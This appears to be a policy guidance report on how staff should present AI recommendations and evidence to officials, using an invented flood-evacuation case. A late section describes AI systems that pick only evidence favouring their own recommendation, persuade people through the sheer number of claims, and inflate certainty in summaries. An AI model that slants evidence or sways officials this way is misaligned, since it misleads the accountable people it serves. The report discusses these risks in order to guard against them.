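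A debate format has a similar risk because it gives both sides equal space. This is reasonable when staff can't tell which side is better supported, but misleading when nearly all the evidence points one way. Lu and colleagues suggest showing the majority view of several second advisers instead of the view of one chosen at random. For example, a package could include this passage: "Five of the six forecasters put the chance above 20%, each using their own data. The sixth puts it at 10% because she expects the storm to pass to the north."

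The people who wrote the recommendation shouldn't decide alone whether an objection is too weak to include, because they have an interest in leaving it out. A colleague who didn't work on the recommendation can make that decision. The dissenter should also approve the sentence that describes their view, so the official doesn't receive a weaker version.

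## Deciding whether and when to show the AI's recommendation

Once staff have gathered the sources, uncertainties, options and disagreements, they have to decide whether and when to show the official the AI's recommendation. An official who reads "evacuate now" first may treat everything after it as support for evacuating. But if staff never show the recommendation, they withhold advice that may be better than the official's own judgement.

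### Four designs

| Design | What the official sees | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | The AI's choice, then the evidence | "A: evacuate now", followed by the package |
| Provisional judgement first | The evidence, then the AI's choice after recording their own | The official writes down A, B or C before seeing the ranking |
| Evidence without a recommendation | The evidence for and against every option | A, B and C in the same format, with no ranks |
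| Recommendation on request | The evidence, and the AI's choice if they ask for it | The ranking appears only if the official clicks a button |

Public bodies typically show officials the AI's recommendation before the officials form their own judgment, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). The paper's example is RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Officials see the rating and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

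### Miller's case for leaving the recommendation out

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Miller argues that most AI advice resembles Bluster's.

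Miller argues that people who receive one answer tend to fixate on it, and that the usual explanation makes this worse because it presents only the case for that answer. Good decision-makers look for evidence against their first idea. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best results came from those who reached an early conclusion and then tried to disprove it. Trainees who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better.

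A system could support this process by giving evidence for and against whichever option the person is considering. It could also shorten the list of options. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor explores the evidence on each. Miller thinks that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation is an improvement, but that it only delays the recommendation, and the explanation that follows still defends a single answer.

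Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The flood decision fits that description if the official has hours to decide. But people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. Miller also acknowledges that the approach doesn't help people judge how much each outcome matters, which is the official's main task in the flood example.

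Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI weighed each feature of a house, such as its age, by comparing how common the feature was in one price band and in the others.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
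|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence on the AI's choice, without naming the choice | 54% | 41% |
| The evidence on all three price bands, with no recommendation | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence on all three bands also gave better probabilities than the other two groups did, and took no longer. The middle row shows the risk of deleting only the recommendation from a package that argues for it, because readers then can't tell what the evidence is about.

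The AI was wrong about half the houses, which gave an advantage to any design that made people rely on it less. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, leaving out the recommendation would produce more right answers only if the system was right less than about 76% of the time. That figure is an upper limit because someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. Evidence can also mislead people when it is shown without a recommendation. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone chose medium.

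### How a recommendation changes the standard of evidence

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) examined more than accuracy. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, three groups received recommendations in different forms, and the fifth could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

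Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also measured each group's "criterion", which is how much evidence people need before they say yes. If two people are equally good at telling real themes from false ones, the one who says yes more readily will accept more false themes but miss fewer real ones.

| Group | Criterion compared with no AI | Statistically significant? |
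|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.19 lower | Yes |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 lower | Yes |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | 0.21 lower | Yes |
| Tools for exploring evidence, no recommendation | 0.09 lower | No |

All three designs with a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people required. The third row matters most for an evidence package, because letting people explore alternatives did not prevent this drop. The last row doesn't prove that exploring evidence had no effect, since the estimate was about half the size of that for a bare recommendation. Benk and Miller also found that people who saw a bare or explained recommendation lowered their standard further between the practice puzzles and the test.

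Leaving out the recommendation took time. Decisions averaged 48.5 seconds with the exploration tools alone and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation.

A lower standard can be better. People without AI were reluctant to say yes, and they should need less evidence when missing something would do great harm. In the flood example, the break-even point for evacuating is only 20%, so an official who would normally wait for 50% should lower their standard. But a recommendation could change the standard without the official noticing or anyone deciding to change it.

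This was an online experiment in which lay participants solved word puzzles, a very different task from deciding whether to order an evacuation. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were participants who knew more about the task. Better evidence on professionals comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

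### The trauma experiment

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from recommendations. They asked 35 clinicians to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to answer. In some cases, a display summarised the findings as they arrived and highlighted anything abnormal. In others, the same display also gave recommendations at the end. Each clinician was due to receive 12 recommendations, of which nine were right.

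The table shows how often the clinicians' final answers were correct.

| Support | Answers chosen during the report | Answers chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

In an experiment with clinicians, AI information with recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.8 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone raised them by a factor of 1.26, which was not significant (0.79 to 1.98). The odds were 1.44 times as high with both as with information alone, but this difference was not significant either (0.96 to 2.14). The experiment therefore supports giving clinicians both, but it doesn't establish that the recommendations caused the improvement.

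The timing is another reason for caution, because clinicians in the recommendation cases were already more accurate during the report, before any recommendation had appeared. In about a third of the decisions, they moved on to the next case before they could see the recommendation. They changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer only twice after an incorrect one. These changes are encouraging, but there were few of them among 408 decisions.

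The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 had ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of overriding a system whose advice would be on record. An accountable official might have the same worry.

### Making people decide first

Asking for a provisional judgement is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each. Some people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to request it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

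When the AI was wrong, people using the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Overall accuracy was similar, at 57% with the forcing designs and 56% without. People found the forcing designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

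Deciding first can also make experts dismiss good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who diagnosed first reported 65%. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they initially disagreed with the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were. They took about as long as the others but found the AI less useful.

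Agudo and colleagues found that judging a case before seeing an AI's rating may protect people from its errors only until they see it. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, with an AI rating of the defendant's guilt that was wrong in the last case. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. After the first group saw the rating, 43% of their final verdicts were right, compared with 34% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seeing the rating first helped when the AI was right, as 63% of those who saw it first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

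A provisional judgement is therefore worth saving even if the official later changes it. The log would show what they thought before the AI influenced them, and they could add which fact changed their mind.

The order made less difference to doctors using a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases. They scored 85% when they used the AI from the start, 82% when they gave their own assessment first, and 75% without AI. The gap between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but the physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). Those who assessed the case first took about a minute longer, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

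In the trial, the physicians pasted their own assessment into the system along with the case, and transcripts suggested that this influenced the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent. Staff should therefore save a language model's answer before entering anything the official has written.

Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

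There is less evidence on recommendations given only on request. Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that people should control when and how AI contributes to their reasoning, which would let an official focus on the point they are considering. But people may not ask when they most need to. In the film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues, only about a third of participants who could request a second opinion did.

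### When time is short

Time pressure tends to make people keep the first answer they had, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two studies that show this. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to accept it.

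A third study compared the two orders directly and found that, under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster, with similar accuracy. None of these studies used experts, but they suggest that a provisional judgement helps little if the official has no time to reconsider it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments by Benk and Miller and by Mastrianni and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Neither found that adding a recommendation to the evidence significantly changed accuracy. The trauma experiment didn't measure how much evidence clinicians required, so recommendations could have led them to require less while improving their decisions.

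The trauma experiment did not fully test Miller's design either. Its display summarised the patient's condition but did not give the arguments for and against each treatment. Many clinicians had already answered when the recommendation appeared, so it often served as a check on a provisional judgement.

The largest difference between the studies may be how much better the AI was than the people using it. Benk and Miller chose puzzles that were about as hard for people as for the AI. In the trauma experiment, recommendations were right 75% of the time, while clinicians without AI were right just over half the time. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 75% without AI, and the AI alone scored at least 87%. The gap was widest in a trial on kidney disease, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Clinicians included the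 right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, while the model alone scored 77.1%.

Hiding a system's answer throws away useful information when the system is much more accurate than its users. If it is no more accurate than they are, its answer adds less and can still distort their judgement. But people may not make full use of an answer even when they see it. The clinicians in the kidney trial did better with AI but still fell well short of the model alone, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments where the AI alone was better than people alone.

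### A rule for choosing

Staff can begin with the system's measured accuracy on similar cases, compared with that of the officials or experts who would otherwise decide.

How accurate a system needs to be before officials see its recommendation depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the house-price experiment, leaving out the recommendation was worthwhile only when the system's accuracy was 76% or less. If following a wrong recommendation did twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, that limit would rise to about 86%. These figures illustrate the trade-off, but agencies should not use them as thresholds because they come from one experiment with lay people.

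Making a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation is useful when the official knows something relevant and will have time to compare the two. An official who knows nothing about rivers, for example, gains little by first guessing the chance of a flood.

| Situation | Suggested design |
|---|---|
| Minutes to decide, and the system has a better record than people in similar cases | Recommendation first, with its probability and any known faults |
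| Minutes to decide, and nobody has tested the system in these conditions | Evidence without a recommendation, and an expert's view if one is available |
| Hours to decide, high stakes, and someone involved knows the subject | Evidence on each option, then a provisional judgement, then the recommendation |
| Hours to decide, high stakes, and nobody involved knows the subject | Evidence on each option while staff find an expert, then the recommendation |
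| Frequent, low-stakes decisions | Recommendation first if the system has the better record, otherwise on request |

No experiment has tested this rule as a whole. The third row has some support from an 18-month study of the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians came to trust the system's predictions when they could compare them with their own assessments. They saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment. The study covered only three clinicians and nine infants, and the clinicians' trust does not establish accuracy.

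In high-stakes cases, staff should hold back a recommendation only temporarily, because an inquiry would probably ask why an official ordered an evacuation, or decided against one, without looking at advice that was already available. If staff leave out the recommendation because nobody has tested the system, they should tell the official that the recommendation exists and why they left it out.

### Applying the rule to the flood

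The official in the flood example has hours to decide, and a river engineer is available. The stakes are high, and nobody knows whether the system works in steep valleys. The third row of the table therefore applies, but hiding only the ranking would achieve little, because anyone who sees the 30% estimate beside the 20% break-even point can work out that the AI ranks A first. Staff would need to withhold the 30% estimate as well.

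They can ask two people for different provisional judgements. The engineer can estimate the chance of a flood from the gauge readings and the rain forecast. The official can decide how high that chance would have to be before evacuating was better than preparing and waiting, which depends on how they weigh the harms. This invented timetable takes 20 minutes:

1. At 21:20, staff give the official the evidence for and against each option, including the loss figures. They leave out the 30% estimate, the expected losses and the ranking.
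2. The official writes down the lowest chance of a serious flood at which they would evacuate. The engineer separately records an estimate.
3. At 21:30, staff show them both the 30% estimate, its range of 15–45% and the ranking.
4. By 21:40, the official decides and records any change of mind, with the reason.

Writing down the threshold first guards against the kind of shift that Benk and Miller observed. If the official wrote 25%, the 30% estimate is above it, so evacuating now is consistent with their standard. If they wrote 35%, they would have to choose B or explain why they lowered the threshold.

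Staff can also show how much harm from a needless evacuation each threshold implies. With the other loss figures unchanged, a 25% threshold implies 2.5 units of harm and a 35% threshold about 3.7, compared with the planners' figure of 2. An official who finds 3.7 too high has good reason to lower the 35% threshold, while one who thinks 3.7 is right has good reason to reject the recommendation.

If water were already entering the streets, the official would have no time for these steps. In that case, staff should give the engineer's view and the latest readings first, and mention the system's ranking only with the warning that nobody has tested the system in a valley like this one.

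## Fitting the package to the reader and the time available

The flood official can follow that timetable because they have 20 minutes and an engineer to call. Many officials will have less time or be less used to statistics, so staff need shorter and plainer versions of the package. Every version leaves something out, and leaving out the wrong information can change the decision.

### What senior officials asked for

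The best evidence on what these readers want comes from the study by Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers ran an exercise on election security, mainly to find out how much technical detail senior officials needed before they would trust intelligence from an AI system.

The officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and asked for corroboration. They would let AI trigger an investigation or suggest where to look next, but did not think it was enough alone to justify high-stakes action.

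This standard is reasonable when there is time to meet it. In the flood example, the obvious corroboration is a reading at the upstream bridge, which takes 40 minutes. An official who refuses to act without that reading is in effect choosing to wait, and waiting may lead to losses.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Only a minority asked for details like how the developers had trained and evaluated the model. But people with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant, who knew very little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Another would have needed to discuss the model with an expert before making a policy decision.

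The exercise measured what made officials confident, which may differ from what would help them decide well. The exclusion is still a problem, because an official who couldn't follow the discussion may have to answer for the result. The chair of such a meeting could take questions from the least technical people first.

### Three layers

Hughes and colleagues recommended presenting the information in layers. The assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical background. A technical annex should be available on request, and an expert should offer a short, optional briefing immediately before any high-stakes meeting that depends on AI. The researchers expected officials to need fewer briefings as they became used to the technology.

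This would have helped both groups in the exercise, but it relies on people asking for what they need, and most participants in the study by Kim and colleagues never opened a link to a source. An annex is therefore suitable for material that supports the first page, but not for anything that could change the choice. The flood system's error rates can go there, but not the fact that nobody has tested the system in a steep valley. Briefing everyone would also be safer, since people may not want to admit that they need an optional briefing.

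The study also called for more training, a scheme to accredit AI systems, and standard wording to describe AI's limitations. The UK government's guidance on uncertainty, published 11 months later, doesn't mention AI. On the same day as that guidance, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) published common standards, which restate principles that the study had already described. The standards let each organisation add its own requirements, so agencies may have rules on AI that they haven't made public. Shared wording would reach many people, because PHIA leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

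Analysts also still seem to need substantially more training, as the June 2026 essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* argues.

### What a single confidence rating hides

Hughes and colleagues also proposed reducing many technical measures to one rating, which they call "dimensionality reduction". It works in four steps:

1. Analysts receive measures such as the system's error rates and the origin of its training data.
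2. They reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time.
3. They combine the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. They use that rating when choosing the probability term and writing the confidence statement in the final assessment.

A busy minister can take in one rating more easily than a page of error rates, but loses information by seeing only the rating. As an invented example, suppose staff test two flood-warning systems on the same 100 past nights, 30 of which had a serious flood. Suppose also that an official evacuates at every warning and otherwise does nothing.

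| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Floods it warned of, out of 30 | 20 | 30 |
| False alarms on the 70 other nights | 0 | 10 |
| Nights it got right, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Extra harm from its mistakes | 160 | 20 |

Both systems are 90% accurate, so they could receive the same rating. But a missed flood causes a loss of 20 where evacuation would have caused 4, a difference of 16, while a false alarm causes a loss of only 2. The first system's mistakes therefore do eight times as much harm as the second's, and an official who sees only the rating can't tell which system they have.

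A rating can also hide a decline. The study cites research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time, as the data they processed became less like their training data. A system that was 95% accurate five years ago and is 75% accurate today could have the same average as one that has always been 85% accurate. The consistency measure should detect the change, but the official would see only a somewhat lower rating and could not tell from it that the system is at its worst now.

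Under this proposal, analysts would keep the detailed measures and officials could ask for them. A low rating also gives officials a good reason to ask questions. The British confidence framework already requires analysts to state their reasons beside each rating, and the same rule would solve much of the problem here. The reason can be short, as in "Moderate confidence: the system has missed one serious flood in three".

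Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that a useful simplification must preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use. For the flood official, the most important relationship is between the 30% estimate and the 20% break-even point, so a version that omits either number has failed, however readable it is. Zhu and colleagues also propose keeping one body of evidence with different views for different audiences. They haven't tested this, but it would at least keep the minister's version consistent with the engineer's.

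### How much skill a reader should need

One person interviewed for the Turing study thought that if a report requires any skill or interpretation from its reader, "it has gone wrong". But the officials who asked how the model had been trained wanted more information than a report that simple would give.

Hughes and colleagues think leaders need some technical training, and point to the pandemic. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and charts. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, said that advisers elsewhere in Europe had similar complaints about their own leaders. This supports the case for training, but also the interviewee's view, since an adviser writing at short notice can't count on the reader having had the training.

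The June 2026 essay suggests a way to satisfy both sides. It argues that analysts don't need to know how to build AI tools, but should be able to ask three sets of questions:

- What is the tool designed to do, and is that what the decision-maker needs to know?
- Were the data used to develop it similar to the data in this case?
- Does its output describe, predict, classify or identify a cause, and what are its limits?

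An official could ask these questions without knowing about computing, and staff could answer them without jargon. Anyone can understand a technical fact such as "Nobody has tested this system in a steep valley." The essay also warns against leaving such questions to specialists, who may have a financial or professional interest in making a tool look impressive.

More detail isn't always safer. One interviewee in the Turing study worried that a long description of a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight than other sources. Staff should therefore include a technical fact on the first page only if it affects the decision, not just to reassure the reader.

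### How summaries lose qualifications

Staff who need a shorter version quickly will probably ask a language model to write it, and the model will often cut the qualifications first. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the models had broadened the conclusions, for example by turning a result about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general, or a finding into advice.

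In one case, a trial found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. The model's summary left out the 26 weeks and called the drug an effective and safe treatment option, though safety was not part of the original conclusion.

Six of the ten models produced significantly broader conclusions than the original abstracts. For medical articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary. The problem depends on the model, since the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

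These models are now old, but newer ones have a related fault. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and task, between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewrites expressed a different degree of certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Telling the models to preserve the original certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

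Repeated rewriting can exaggerate certainty further. When one Claude model paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% of them expressed more certainty than the original after one round and 40% did after five. In the scientific texts, most of the change came in the first round.

The percentages are approximate because another language model judged which sentence was more certain. Its judgments matched the overall view of 129 people, who often disagreed among themselves, better than the average person's did. People exaggerate too, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings become inflated as they pass through the media.

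One possible reason comes from *Generics in science communication* (2026), which found that language models rated unqualified scientific generalisations as more credible than either laypeople or experts did.

Numbers can disappear along with the caveats. In a climate policy example from *Sci2Pol* (2025), an expert's brief stated how much more carbon dioxide would be removed each year by 2030 and by 2050, but GPT-4o's version gave only a general description. For the flood, a model might turn "unlikely (30%; plausible range 15–45%)" into "a significant risk", which sounds reasonable but which the official can't compare with 20%.

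Staff can reduce these losses by copying certain sentences word for word, including those that give the probability, its range, the confidence statement and any dissent. They should also write each short version from the full package, because summarizing a summary may add more distortion. Someone then needs to check every number and every "may" against the full package.

### Who should compile the package

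A system that writes the page for its own recommendation can select the evidence that supports it, although this arrangement takes the least work. It could report the heavy rain forecast, the high reading at the town bridge and the harm from doing nothing, but leave out the second model's 12%, and the page would still contain only true sentences and citations that pass a check.

Officials may not notice that an AI system is swaying them, judging by *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human experts they faced. On British policy questions, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did.

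The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up (r = 0.05). When limited to messages of human length and speed, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

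These were text conversations with members of the public, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A written briefing gives the reader more time to think, and an official has more reason to check it. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that doesn't help when the official decides the same night. The results are a good reason to limit how many claims a system can put in front of an official. A page limit does this, but it won't stop the system from picking the twelve claims that most favor its recommendation.

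Someone else should therefore choose what goes on the page. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) recommend that a named person answer for each decision a model contributes to, and that people check the model's output against the original sources. They also want policymakers to disclose what the model did, in more detail when it contributed to the substance. They disclose that a language model drafted the summary table in their own paper.

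A named person who compiles the package can be biased too. Human analysts left the caveats out of the Iraq dossier, and the emergency planners in the flood example would have to run the evacuation they were describing. Ideally, the compiler should have no stake in the system or the operation. A small council may have no such person on duty at night, but it can choose the form's headings before the flood season. If the form has a line for disagreement, whoever fills it in has to write something there or leave a visible gap.

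Much of the work can still be automated. Ordinary software can copy the estimates, times and losses from the saved record, and a language model can suggest wording. The person compiling the package then decides what the official sees, checks it and signs it.

### One page for the flood

A page limit also guards against overload. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reviews research showing that people judge less well when they have to compare too many options or too many features of each. When their attention is stretched, they also tend to stop looking early and give too little weight to rare events. This is especially dangerous for the flood official, because a serious flood is the less likely outcome but does the most harm. A short page could still overload its reader if the information is in a confusing order.

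Staff hand over the invented page below at 21:30, after the official has written down a threshold for evacuating. The version they hand over at 21:20 leaves out the recommendation, the probabilities, the break-even figures and the expected losses.

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Your decision | Evacuate now (A), prepare and decide by 03:40 (B), or do nothing (C). You may order an evacuation only if there is a serious danger to life. |
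| AI recommendation | A. It is better than B if the chance of a serious flood is above 20%. |
| Chance of a serious flood | Unlikely (30%; plausible range 15–45%). |
| Analytic confidence | Low. The range allows for the broken upstream gauge, but not for our uncertainty about whether the system works in steep valleys. |
| Main sources | The 30% depends mainly on the 18:00 rain forecast. The upstream gauge has been offline since 17:40, and the system's estimate of that level uses the same forecast. |
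| Disagreement | The river authority's model gives 12%, which favours B. It uses the same forecast but assumes the river upstream has not risen since 17:40. The river engineer would wait. |
| Harm if it floods, or if not | A: 4 or 2 (expected loss 2.6). B: 10 or 0.5 (3.35). C: 20 or 0 (6.0). |
| Who is affected | Care home residents bear half the harm of a needless evacuation, and nearly half the harm if we do nothing and it floods. |
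| Another option | Move only the care home residents now and prepare everyone else. Rough expected loss 3.14, between A and B. |
| Your judgement | At 30%, A is better than B only if a needless evacuation does less than about 3.1 units of harm. The planners put it at 2. |
| Time | Reading the upstream level by hand takes 40 minutes. New rain forecast at midnight. Latest safe time to start evacuating: 03:40. Exit road open at 21:30. |
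| Compiled by | The duty officer, who does not run the AI system. Source table and option log in the annex. |

Earlier sections give the calculations behind these figures. The page included a fact if it could change the choice, make the order unlawful or affect how long the official could wait.

The town gauge tends to read high when debris collects, but this went in the annex because A ranks first even without that gauge. The annex also covers the dawn evacuation and the plan to divert water onto farmland, since no change in the forecast would make either worth considering again. The package leaves out the resident's remark that the river looked normal, which is too weak to present alongside a second model. It also leaves out the system's explanation of its choice, which would have added an argument for A but no evidence.

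The map of streets likely to flood was harder to place. It leaves out an estate built in 2022, which doesn't affect whether A ranks first but matters a great deal to the estate's residents. Staff should tell the crews who would carry out the evacuation about the omission directly, rather than leave it in an annex they may never open.

### Two minutes to decide

Now suppose the official is dealing with a landslide elsewhere and can take only a two-minute call. The facts about the flood are the same. The duty officer could read this out in under a minute, leaving time for a question:

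> "You can order an evacuation if there is a serious danger to life. The river engineer would wait. The upstream gauge has been offline since 17:40 and the rain forecast is from 18:00. The AI system estimates a 30% chance of a serious flood and recommends evacuating now, but nobody has tested it in a valley like this one. A second model estimates 12%. Evacuating is better than waiting if you think the chance is above 20%. If we evacuate and it stays dry, people can go home, but if we wait and it floods, some may leave too late. The exit road is open. Do you want to evacuate, or prepare and decide again by 03:40?"

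When there are only minutes to decide, the call provides answers to the four questions on the question sheet. The engineer and the readings come before the untested system's recommendation.

The version for the call leaves out the 15–45% range because the two models already show that the estimate could fall on either side of 20%. It leaves out the confidence rating because it already gives the most important reason for that rating in plain words. It omits option C because even the lowest estimate on the full page, 12%, is well above the 5% at which doing nothing becomes the best choice. It also omits the rough figure for moving only the care home, because that option is worse than A at 30% and explaining it would have taken up much of the call.

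Leaving out the loss figures is the most serious cut, because the official then has to accept the 20% threshold without seeing the judgement about harm it is based on. The cut is much easier to defend if the official or an elected council approved the figures before the flood season.

If the official chooses to prepare and wait, staff should send the full page straight after the call, while the decision can still be changed. They should also save a recording or the exact words of the call, because an inquiry will need to know what the official heard before deciding, and the full page would misrepresent that.

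## Testing whether officials understand the package

The flood page seems clear to the staff who wrote it, but they already know what it means. An official who misreads "low" analytic confidence as meaning that a flood is unlikely will also find the page clear and have no reason to ask about it. Before the flood season, staff can give the page to officials who have never seen it and ask them questions with right and wrong answers.

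### Why feeling informed isn't evidence of understanding

Asking readers what they think of a summary is easier than testing whether they understand it. *Policymakers' and other stakeholders' perceptions of key considerations for health system decisions* reports a survey of 112 people with experience of such decisions. More than 90% rated every part of a proposed evidence summary as important. Answers like these can help staff choose headings, but they don't show whether readers would understand the text below them.

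Readers can prefer a format without understanding its content any better. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (Sharp, Baki and colleagues, 2022) reviews five randomised trials of ways to summarise medical research. In one, by Buljan and colleagues, 99 patient representatives read the same findings as either an infographic or plain text. The infographic scored 33 out of 50 for reading experience and the text 22.5, but both groups had a median score of 7 out of 10 on the knowledge questions.

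In another of the trials, by Opiyo and colleagues, health professionals in Kenya received evidence before a meeting to write guidelines. They rated a short report with more detail behind it as clearer and more accessible than a full research review. Yet the odds of a correct answer were lower with the short report (odds ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.21), though that difference could be due to chance.

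Summaries can also lead readers to form opinions without teaching them much. In *Do evidence summaries increase health policy-makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018) describe a trial by Masset and colleagues of a policy brief on farming programmes. The brief increased the number of readers who had an opinion about the strength of the evidence, but did little to change existing opinions. Half the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up.

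Petkovic and colleagues found six randomised trials. The summaries had mixed effects on understanding and little or no effect on the use of evidence in decisions, though only two trials measured that use. One of those two, by Dobbins and colleagues, covered 108 Canadian public health departments. Emailing staff links to relevant research did not significantly change how much they said they had considered research in a recent decision. But the departments that received the emails introduced about 1.7 more of the recommended kinds of policy on average (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.0). People's own accounts of how they use evidence may therefore be a poor guide to their actions.

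### Where summary tables help

Researchers have tested the summary-of-findings table more than most formats. It comes from GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Each row covers one outcome, such as infection, and gives the risk with and without the treatment.

Sharp and colleagues report a small trial with 33 people from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. Of those who had the review with the table, 93% correctly identified the risk for untreated patients, compared with 44% of those who had the review without it. For treated patients, the figures were 87% and 11%. The table did not significantly improve answers to the other two questions, about which outcomes were important and how confident the reviewers were.

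Small changes to a table can greatly affect how well readers understand it. When Carrasco-Labra and colleagues compared a redesigned table with the existing one, correct answers rose by 62 and 63 percentage points on two of seven questions and barely changed on the others. One of those two questions was about the difference in risk between two groups, which the new table stated in its own column. In a trial by Vandvik and colleagues, guideline writers were more likely to correctly identify the period the results covered when it appeared in the table rather than only in a footnote. Staff should therefore print any figure the official will need, such as the 20% threshold, where the official will look for it.

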